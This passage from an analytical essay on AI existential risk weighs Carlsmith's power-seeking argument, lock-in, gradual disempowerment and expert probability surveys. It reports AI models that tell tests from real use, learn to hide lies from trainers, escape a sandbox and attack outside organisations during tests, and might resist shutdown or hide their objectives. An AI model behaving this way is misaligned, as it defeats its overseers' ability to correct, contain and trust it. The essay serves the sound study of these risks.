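- Developers could build a secret loyalty into systems that a government or army later adopts.
- A small group could have sole access to AI that surpasses human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

Proposed safeguards include training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, having outsiders inspect them for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most powerful ones. The first proposal also points to a weakness in the argument that AI makes coups easier, because an army of machines that reliably refused illegal orders would be harder to turn against a country than frightened conscripts. The danger depends on who sets the machines' rules, and no government has yet handed its army and civil service over to AI. People might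 also lose influence gradually, without anybody seizing power.

Permanence is the most speculative premise. Dictatorships have ended because the dictator died, subordinates turned on him or foreign powers defeated him. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove all these causes. An AI system does not age, its goals can be restored from exact copies if they drift, and a regime that ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemies. Such a regime could last for an extremely long time, but the argument assumes that the rulers would understand their own AI well enough to trust it with everything, and that no group would break away before the regime had secured control.

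If all the premises hold, the argument leads to an existential catastrophe more directly than Kemp's or Rafizadeh's. But inequality plays a smaller part in it than the phrase "deepening inequalities" suggests. AI makes the order permanent, and today's inequality matters mainly because it helps determine who will own the machines.

Even then, not every permanent inequality would be an existential catastrophe. A few thousand families might own nearly everything forever. If everyone else is poor and powerless, a future that might have been worth 100 could be worth 5. That loss easily passes Greaves's test and is what Bostrom calls a flawed realisation. If the families own just as much but everyone else lives comfortably, the future might be worth 70, and the loss of 30 is too small even if the threshold is 50%. The Gini coefficient could be the same in both worlds. Someone who thinks that living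 at the owners' mercy spoils even a comfortable life would score the second world much lower, and could reasonably call it an existential catastrophe.

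## The argument that AI is an existential risk, premise by premise

AI that obeys its owners could let a few people rule permanently, but most warnings about extinction concern systems that act against everyone's wishes, including their owners'. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided this worry into six claims and gave each a probability in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on such risks. Anyone who rejects his conclusion can point to the claim they think is wrong.

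### Malicious use, loss of control and slow erosion

Carlsmith deals with loss of control, only one of three main ways AI might cause a catastrophe. The other two are malicious use and the slow erosion of human influence.

In malicious use, a person who intends harm uses an AI system for skill they lack. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked a request for help with research that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, progressively more harmful, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk*. The same kind of research can help develop vaccines, so a company can't always tell a dangerous request from a useful one.

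Loss of control means that an AI system acts against human intentions and people can no longer stop or correct it. In Bostrom's best-known illustration, an AI told by its makers to produce as many paper clips as possible ends up turning the whole Earth into paper clip factories, without any malice towards the people in its way.

In the erosion scenario, people hand over more and more of their work and decisions to AI until they have little influence left. This could happen without an attacker or an AI escaping human control. Chirag Shah, who studies AI at the University of Washington, called the idea of AI killing everyone "very far-fetched" in FOX 13 Seattle's *UW professor says real risk of artificial intelligence may already be here*. He worries instead that people are "slowly hacking away" at the foundations of education, professional training and democracy.

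A safeguard against one of these dangers can make another worse. A system that always did exactly what its user asked would never escape control, but it would be ideal for a terrorist. It also would not stop people from handing over their decisions to AI.

### Carlsmith's premises and his arithmetic

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, engineering, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Their plans are based on a fairly accurate picture of what they would gain by having power over people. He calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

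Each probability in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true. The running product is therefore the chance that all the premises down to and including that row are true.

| By 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Building systems that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
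| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5% and would add a percentage point or two for cases of power-seeking that don't fit all the premises. In May 2022 he said his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he didn't give new figures for the individual premises.

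Modest disagreements about the premises produce large disagreements about the result. Carlsmith puts both the difficulty of building safe systems (premise 3) and the step to disempowerment (premise 5) at 40%. With his other figures unchanged, someone who puts both at 20% gets a result of 1.3%, and someone who puts both at 60% gets 11.6%. These two people differ by a factor of three on each premise but by a factor of nine on the result. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also says that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

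Splitting the argument into premises can also distort the estimate. People hesitate to call anything 95% certain, so each extra premise tends to lower the final probability. They may also judge the later premises without fully imagining that the earlier ones have come true. If the world had built powerful systems that nobody knew how to make safe, the later steps might look more likely. Carlsmith tried versions with fewer premises as a check, but he already had his first answer in mind.

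Cappelen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the question round and ask how humanity might survive. They describe four ways:

- AI never becomes extremely powerful because of some scientific barrier.
- Humanity bans the research.
- Powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- People reliably detect and switch off the dangerous ones.

Humanity is doomed only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of saving humanity when the ones before it have failed, the chance of doom is about 6%. If each has a 20% chance, it is 41%. In Carlsmith's layout, a worried person has to defend every step towards disaster, while in this one a calm person has to say what will prevent it. Someone who gives middling answers to both sets of questions may find that the answers contradict each other.

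The most pessimistic position requires high probabilities for almost every premise. Nate Soares, in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, argues that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, the most likely outcome is that everyone on Earth will die. Even if the first two of Carlsmith's premises are certain, the other four would each have to be about 85% likely, on average, to make disaster more likely than not. Soares's conclusion is also stronger than Carlsmith's, because humanity could be disempowered and still survive.

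### Whether anyone will build such systems

Carlsmith gave a 35% chance that APS systems would not be feasible by 2070, and a 20% chance that, if they were feasible, there would be little incentive to build them. Sceptics used to put considerable weight on these doubts, but events have since weakened both.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, described AI models as impressive but easily fooled and prone to failures of logic. Models still make things up, but Reporter.gr's *Πόσο ρεαλιστικές είναι οι προβλέψεις για αφανισμό της ανθρωπότητας σε 10 χρόνια;*, which relays a Washington Post article in Greek, describes AI agents that have passed milestones in mathematics and broken into companies' servers. Nathan Lambert, formerly a senior researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, said he did not at first take seriously Dario Amodei's prediction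 that AI would take over software engineers' work. AI now writes Lambert's code, but he added that people who were right about recent trends won't necessarily be right about more speculative things, such as extinction.

Carlsmith's doubt about incentives is also less convincing now. He thought that planning might not be very useful, and that collections of narrow, specialised tools might do the work instead. Companies now compete to sell agents, which are useful largely because they can plan. Treating the first two premises as certain, while keeping Carlsmith's other four figures, raises the estimate from 5% to about 10%. The evidence does not justify that certainty, since today's agents do not clearly meet his definition of an APS system, but much of the original uncertainty has gone.

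A more durable objection is that powerful AI will spread slowly and under human control. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without being anything like a separate species. It uses "normal" to describe today's AI, to predict the foreseeable future and to recommend how to treat the technology. In slides with the same title, Narayanan distinguishes the invention of a method, the innovation that turns it into products, and its diffusion as people adopt the products and organisations adapt to them. He sees a big gap between an invention, such as large language models, and a product, such as an AI code editor, and points out that a model's test scores don't show whether the product is useful. If the whole process takes decades, as it did with electricity, people will have time to notice failures and correct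 them.

One reply, *ai is not normal technology*, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. A second weakness is that slow adoption protects people only from systems that must be adopted before they can do damage. The agents that caused the most serious incident of 2026 were running in a company's internal tests, and no customer had bought them. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for jobs and the economy, where a system has to fit into an organisation before it can change much.

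Other sceptics object mainly to the dates. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute, told Broad and Metz "We are very far away" in *AI could possibly end humanity*, a New York Times story of September 2026. He said that if he had to choose, he would worry about a virus escaping a laboratory and killing millions rather than an AI doing so. The same month the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejected the idea that humanity might be gone by 2030, although he accepts that AI has many real risks. Both men could be right and Carlsmith's argument could still hold, because it covers the period to 2070. Etzioni's comparison also treats the virus and the AI as separate threats, whereas in malicious use the AI helps someone make the virus.

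### Whether the systems would seek power

Developers train an AI system by adjusting it until it behaves well by some measure. They don't write its objectives into it directly, and they don't fully understand what it has learned. Carlsmith gives the example of a system whose trainers penalise it for lying. It might learn not to lie, or it might learn not to tell lies that the trainers would detect, and it would behave the same way in training in either case.

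Even so, he thought the problem was more likely than not to be manageable. A system only needs to be safe in the situations it will actually meet, and developers can limit its abilities, monitor it and train hard against any power-seeking they observe. He expected ordinary testing to expose many problems before release. The risk of lawsuits, regulation and public anger also gives companies reason not to release a system they are unsure of.

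This reassurance depends on systems behaving in tests as they do elsewhere. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that models increasingly distinguished tests from real use. A clean test result is weaker evidence if the model may have recognised the test. Shah makes the related point that agents might do the right thing 95% of the time without anyone knowing in advance when they won't.

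Many people who worry about AI rely on the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that power is useful for almost any goal, so systems with very different goals will all tend to seek it. For example, a system that delivers parcels has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't then deliver them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for existential risk needs a strong version of this thesis and that the leading defences of the thesis support only weaker ones. Money and power are useful for almost any human goal, but most people don't rob banks and hardly anyone tries to take over a country, so usefulness alone doesn't show that an agent will go to such extremes.

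Carlsmith can reply that his fourth premise only requires some systems to seek power, not most, in a world where many developers with very different standards of caution are using systems that are hard to make safe. That is a fair answer for the premise about damage. But the strong version of the thesis matters again at the next step, because a few power-seeking systems among many obedient ones would probably not disempower humanity. The power-seeking would have to be widespread or extraordinarily effective, and Thorstad's objection applies to the claim that it would be widespread.

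For a long time, the evidence on this point was mostly theoretical. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found strong evidence that AI systems exploit flaws in the goals people set for them, but no public example of a system seeking power in the real world against its developers' intentions.

The threshold of $1 trillion in damage is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith gave a 35% chance that misaligned systems would never do that much harm, partly because he expected people to see smaller failures first and respond. Climate change kept him from being more confident. A warning doesn't help much if the people who receive it disagree or profit from carrying on. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus about warming in the 1980s, but emissions were still rising when he wrote.

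### From costly damage to permanent disempowerment

A trillion dollars of damage falls far short of ending human control. Carlsmith cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, and governments stayed in charge throughout. To disempower humanity, AI systems would have to obtain computing power, money, factories or weapons, and keep them from people who were trying to take them back with AI systems of their own. Carlsmith accepts all this. His 40% estimate for the step from damage to disempowerment assumes that the world has already suffered the trillion-dollar failures without fixing their cause.

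The most detailed study of how AI might go further and kill everyone is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published by RAND, an American research organisation that works largely on national security. In it, Michael Vermeer and colleagues examined nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and deliberate manipulation of the climate as possible means. Vermeer, who described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, regards pandemics and nuclear war as more tangible concerns than doom from AI.

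RAND's researchers thought that even an all-out nuclear war would probably leave survivors, because people are so numerous and live in so many places. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave about 800,000 people alive. To cause extinction, something would then have to find and kill them, including those in isolated communities. Manipulating the climate could in theory make the Earth uninhabitable if someone produced enormous quantities of gases that trap heat thousands of times more strongly than carbon dioxide. Producing that much gas would take a large industry, which would be hard to hide.

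The study quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) lists four things an AI system would need in order to cause extinction: the objective of doing so, control over the physical systems that make the threat possible, the ability to get help from people while hiding its purpose, and the means to keep going once nobody was left to maintain it. The study concludes that extinction threats "cannot be ruled out" but that anyone attempting one would have to overcome significant constraints. It also finds that AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons, because the command systems have strict safeguards, but warns that this could change if governments made AI part of the decision to launch.

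This is good evidence that even a very capable system would have difficulty causing human extinction. It is weaker evidence against Carlsmith's argument, which ends with humanity losing power rather than going extinct. The difficulty of killing the last 800,000 people doesn't affect whether eight billion people could lose control of their future.

Richards and colleagues base a different argument on physical limits. They observe that species have wiped out others by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment, and say AI is doing none of these. People supply AI with its electricity, chips and buildings. They argue that a superintelligent system would presumably realise this and try to preserve humanity, unless mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories all ran without human labour. Robotics is advancing much more slowly than software, so they expect such an economy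 to take a long time to develop, with many chances for people to intervene.

Unlike the essay's remarks about what models can do, this argument is not out of date, and it gives a strong reason to doubt that AI could kill everyone soon. But depending on people doesn't guarantee their freedom, since slave owners depended entirely on the people they enslaved. A system that needed human workers would have a reason to keep them alive, and perhaps healthy, but no obvious reason to let them decide anything.

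Richards and colleagues also liken the concern about extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God, however unlikely his existence, because being wrong would mean an infinite loss. The comparison works against anyone who multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous loss, but not against Carlsmith, because his estimate of 5% is not tiny. To use it against him, a critic would first have to show that his premises deserve much lower probabilities.

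Vermeer doubts that anyone can supply reliable figures. In September 2026 he said that predictions of extinction from AI are "better understood as prophecies", because they all rest on assumptions that nobody can test. He is largely right about the step to disempowerment, for which there are no past cases to count. But someone who puts the probability at almost zero faces the same difficulty, so his point supports a wide range of estimates rather than a low estimate.

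Hardly anyone disputes the last premise, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. The main doubt is that the AI systems that took over might create something valuable, as Greaves's conscious successors to humanity might. Carlsmith thinks it unwise to count on this, because greater intelligence does not bring better goals. A program designed to lose at chess would not start trying to win as it became more intelligent. He can imagine a good future in which people share power with AI, but he wants them to choose it knowingly.

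### Decisive and accumulative risk

People often imagine an AI catastrophe as a single event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), calls this the decisive hypothesis. She quotes Toby Ord as a proponent, since he defines an existential catastrophe as "the decisive moment of human history". She contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller harms, each usually classified as an ethical or social problem, build up until they pass a critical threshold.

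Disinformation, for example, might leave people unable to agree on basic facts, surveillance might make them afraid to organise, and AI-assisted attacks might make banks and hospitals unreliable. A society could survive any one of these, but together they might weaken it so much that it could no longer withstand a shock such as a war or a financial crisis. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that no single system or event causes this type of catastrophe. Inspecting one model before release would therefore do little to prevent it.

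Kasirzadeh's scenario resembles Kemp's account of collapse, with AI in place of inequality. Like Kemp, she would have to show that nobody could rebuild after the collapse. The accumulated harms are only a risk factor until the final shock arrives.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could gradually lose influence without any collapse. It observes that large institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to create it and pass it on. If AI systems can fill these roles better or more cheaply, each institution has a reason to use them, and one that holds back will lose out to its competitors. As institutions come to need people less, they have less reason to pay attention to what people want.

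The changes would reinforce one another. Companies that employed few people could still lobby governments, and a government that drew most of its revenue from those companies would depend less on its citizens' consent. None of this requires a hostile AI or a sudden leap in ability. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes one possible end point, in which people lose their jobs to AI and can no longer afford what they need to survive.

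Governments would have to let that end point come about. An economy that AI had made very rich could easily afford to feed everyone, and voters who could see their incomes disappearing would have every reason to insist on it while they still had the power. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that people may not recognize the first losses. Each time someone lets a system make a decision, the result may well be better, and by the time people object they may have few means of enforcing their wishes. They don't consider the outcome inevitable, but they think preventing it would take new research, regulation and international cooperation.

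*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both theories and identifies an assumption they share, that AI will keep progressing without interruption while human influence declines. The assumption is a bigger problem for Kasirzadeh than for Kulveit. A society whose banks, power supply and institutions were failing might be unable to keep building advanced chips and data centres, so the AI causing the damage could weaken too. In Kulveit's account, the economy continues to thrive and only people lose their influence.

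Both theories are weakest on permanence. Ordinary people have had very little influence for most of history and have sometimes gained more. If they could do so again, the erosion of their influence would be a grave injustice but not an existential catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues' best reason for thinking the erosion could last is that people whom nobody needs can't strike or refuse to cooperate, which also applies to rule by a small group.

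Carlsmith's argument falls between the decisive and accumulative types. It doesn't require a sudden leap in ability or a single dominant system, and humanity could lose power to many competing systems. Unlike Kulveit's account, it does require systems that seek power against their makers' intentions, so someone convinced that no AI would ever disobey could dismiss it but would still have to answer Kulveit's.

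### What the incidents of 2026 support

In 2021 Carlsmith used the term "warning shots" for evidence that ought to alarm people, such as early AI agents lying to people, breaking out of contained environments or gaining access to resources without permission. Five years later, agents did at least two of these things.

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that two of its models had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, and hacked into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. Michael Klare (2026), in *How AI Could Kill Us All*, explains that OpenAI was testing the models by having them run complex cyberattacks, and the models had launched multiple agents to do the work. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had broken into the computers of three organisations during misconfigured tests.

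Commentators draw opposite conclusions from these events. Klare takes the Hugging Face attack as proof that a superintelligent AI would have "its own aspirations and preferences" and no loyalty to people. The Los Angeles Times column argues that the agents' handlers still controlled them, and had encouraged the behaviour and then stopped paying attention.

Both go too far. The agents may only have been trying to do well on the test, which would not require aspirations of their own. But they attacked an outside company against the intentions of the people running the test, so it is hard to describe them as under control. The column is right that people chose to train and test the agents for hacking, which makes the attack weaker evidence about systems given other tasks.

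In *Etzioni on AI*, Etzioni (2026) describes a debate with the physicist Max Tegmark over whether the breakout was rogue AI or human error. The breakout could easily have been both. A mistake in the sandbox can explain how the agents got out, but not why they then attacked someone. Carlsmith's argument also assumes human error throughout, since it is about people using systems they wrongly believe to be safe. Etzioni and Tegmark agreed on the practical lesson that AI systems should get only the access they need.

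The incidents support part of Carlsmith's argument by showing that AI agents can exceed their permitted scope in pursuit of a goal and that a leading company's containment can fail. They also provide some of the examples of power-seeking that were missing in 2023, although access to another company's computers during a test is a very limited kind of power. The damage was far below $1 trillion. Amodei has warned that a swarm of agents could soon take over much of the internet, but even that scenario, which some experts consider far-fetched, involves damage in the billions of dollars.

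Several further steps separate these events from human extinction:

- The systems would have to pursue an aim that lasted beyond a single task and conflicted with human survival.
- They would have to go on running after people discovered them, on computers that their developers could not switch off.
- They would need physical means of killing people on a vast scale, such as pathogens or weapons, and not just access to data.
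- They would have to overcome the combined response of governments, companies and other AI systems.
- They would have to kill the scattered survivors, and then maintain their own power supply and machinery without human help.

The sandbox escape is slight evidence for the second step, since it shows that agents can reach computers outside their developer's environment, but it does not show that they could have stayed there. Broad and Metz report that companies can still shut such systems off, though some experts fear that future ones will resist. The incidents have almost no bearing on the other steps. The International AI Safety Report, published before the incidents, judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a serious loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, and the incidents are consistent with both parts of that judgement. In an MIT Technology Review analysis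 summarised in Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?*, one contributor sees no realistic way for present-day AI to kill everyone, while another is more cautious because some developments once dismissed as speculative have since happened.

The response to the incidents is also evidence, because Carlsmith's estimate depends partly on whether people react to early failures. Two members of the US House of Representatives have introduced a Kill Switch Act, which would make the largest AI companies set up a way to disable dangerous systems quickly. Some company executives have called for slower development. Carlsmith hoped for reactions like these, but he also warned that a fix may change a system's visible behaviour without changing its objectives. More capable systems will be better at predicting what people will detect. If there are fewer incidents in the next few years, developers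 may have solved the problem, or their systems may have become better at hiding it.

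## How probable experts think an AI catastrophe is

Carlsmith's 5% was one person's estimate. Many people who work on AI now give their own figure for P(doom), their name for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. One person may mean extinction and another a permanent loss of control, and many give no date by which it would happen. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who considers it effectively zero.

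Researchers have tried to get beyond individual opinions by putting the same question to many people, including AI researchers and forecasters with good track records.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at five leading conferences or in one leading journal, and 2,778 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

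AI Impacts randomly gave each person one of three versions of the question. About half estimated how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to human extinction or to a loss of power "similarly permanent and severe". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. A quarter answered the same question about only the next 100 years, and their median was also 5%. The others estimated the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would lead to such an outcome, and their median was 10%.

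AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the general question, the median answer rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%.

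The median doubled in 14 months, but researchers probably became only somewhat more worried, and their concern probably grew much less than that. The mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers like 1%, 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a small share of respondents raise their estimates. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a figure of at least 10%, depending on the question. In 2024, 51% did across the three versions combined.

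The answers also vary widely. In 2024, a quarter of the respondents gave 1% or less, and a quarter gave 25% or more. The commentator Richard Hanania concludes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the field "can't agree on anything". The researchers do disagree about the size of the risk, but about three quarters of them put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 1% or more, and few people would accept odds like that from a new medicine or a power station.

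Researchers who give a probability for an AI catastrophe do not necessarily consider it the most pressing danger. When AI Impacts asked about the next 30 years, 83% of respondents said that AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while only 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern.

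### The forecasting tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate on earlier short-range questions, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams that included both groups, read other teams' arguments and revised their figures. The Institute offered prizes for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy.

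| Outcome caused by AI by 2100 | AI experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 3% | 0.4% |
| Death of at least 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.1% |

Both groups thought a catastrophe with many survivors several times more likely than extinction. Neither outcome includes a future in which everyone lives but AI systems rule, whereas AI Impacts' respondents had to count such a future. The experts' 3% and the researchers' 5% are therefore answers to different questions, although people often quote them side by side. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* says the tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3%, but does not mention that the superforecasters' figure was about an eighth of that.

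Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap between the groups. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its figures predate the systems people now argue about.

When the Institute later checked the participants' short-range forecasts, it found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall and that both had underestimated AI. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters also underestimated AI's progress in contests run by the statistician Jacob Steinhardt, and that experts did worse than the forecasters. These results give little reason to trust either group much more than the other about the year 2100. People who underestimated what AI can do have not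 necessarily underestimated the harm it will cause, though someone who thinks capable systems are dangerous should probably raise both estimates.

### Newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in 2025 with 339 experts and also regularly surveys superforecasters and members of the public. From 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Institute asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

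| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Even in the rapid scenario, the figure for 2100 is slightly below the 12% that experts gave in 2022 without assuming that scenario. The two groups had different members, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

The overall risk depends on how likely each scenario is. *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel, reports that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. If the risk in the remaining cases is between 2% and 10%, the overall risk by 2100 is roughly 4 to 8%. This is only a rough guide, because medians don't strictly combine in this way and one reader of the announcement argued that the Institute had misreported the answers behind the 23% and 28%.

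The panel's forecasts for a much smaller disaster are very different. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters evidently expect AI to do harm, but in 2022 they disagreed with the experts about how severe it would be.

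A low threshold for catastrophe also explains the most alarming recent result. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing how others reasoned. In late 2025, 272 AI experts rated 24 risks. A loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, so Hurricane Katrina would qualify, although it isn't considered an existential catastrophe. The experts thought 18 of the risks each had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years if policies did not change. They thought five, including environmental harm and "inequality & unemployment", would still be above 10% if governments and companies took practical precautions.

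Newspaper polls this autumn have mostly confirmed how divided experts are. *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, by 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors in Gothenburg gave 60 to 80%. Others called the evidence very weak, and some declined to give a number because they thought nobody knew enough.

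### Why the groups disagree

The Institute followed its tournament with a smaller, more intensive study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The study recruited 11 AI experts who were worried about the technology and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters. The two groups spent weeks reading and discussing each other's arguments and making forecasts. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, which left the concerned group's estimate more than 150 times as high.

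The study defined catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse so deep that the world's population or economy stayed tiny for a million years. A prosperous world permanently ruled by machines would not have counted, so the concerned group's 20% forecast is more extreme than it first appears.

The organisers asked both sides to find cruxes, questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do, or a similar body would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by about one percentage point. A sceptic could accept that a system had these abilities and still expect people to contain it, while a worried person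 could take a negative result to mean only that the danger would arrive later.

This finding is discouraging for anyone who hopes a few more years of evidence will settle the argument. The sceptics had heard the case for concern at length, so ignorance of it can't explain their position. They also didn't think AI would always turn out well. Over the next thousand years, they saw a 30% chance that it would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, close to the concerned group's 40%.

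Much of the dispute is therefore about how fast change will happen and how much weight to give the past. The sceptics reasoned that anything has rarely come close to destroying humanity and that societies usually change slowly, so they wanted strong evidence before expecting otherwise. The concerned participants thought history was a poor guide to machines more capable than people, since no such machines had existed before.

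Other studies have found a similar split over how fast AI will progress. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Superforecasters gave it an 8% chance. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but those at universities were more likely than those at the leading companies to doubt that it would lead to explosive progress.

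Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, published in 2025, points to a further cause. One cluster of experts saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of the instrumental convergence thesis. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

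Field thinks that researchers who worry about safety should explain its basic concepts better. That may help, but people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it, so their doubt could also be why they don't know the concepts. The sceptics in *Roots of Disagreement* had weeks to study the concepts and hardly changed their minds. People who are already worried about AI are also more likely to become experts on its dangers, so specialists may have been concerned before they gained their expertise.

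### Toby Ord's table

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated the chance that various dangers would cause an existential catastrophe within the next 100 years.

| Danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI whose goals conflict with humanity's | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All dangers together | 1 in 6 |

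The asteroid figure comes from craters and telescope surveys, while the AI figure is a judgement. Ord explained in an interview that he saw about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century and, if they did, an 80% chance of surviving the transition. Someone who now considers the first step almost certain but keeps the 80% would put the risk at about 1 in 5.

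Ord warned that each of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. If his AI figure were three times too high and his climate figure three times too low, AI would be at about 3% and climate change at 0.3%, so AI would still be the greater danger by a factor of ten. The ranking therefore doesn't require exact figures, but it does require trusting Ord to be right within a factor of three about something that has never happened. The figures also cover only existential catastrophe, so a person could accept both and still expect climate change, which is already causing deaths, to kill more people this century.

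Writers who cite Ord's estimate have not always kept his definition. A table in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) presents the 1 in 10 as a probability of human extinction, but extinction is only one of the outcomes his estimate covers.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he published in 2024, Ord said that the risk from climate change had fallen since he wrote the book and the risk from nuclear war had risen. For AI, he described changes in both directions. Language models learn from human writing, which might make it easier to give them human values, but companies had begun to race each other. He did not publish a new table, but his remark to Harlan in September 2026 ranked AI above climate change, as the old table had.

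### The personal estimates of September 2026

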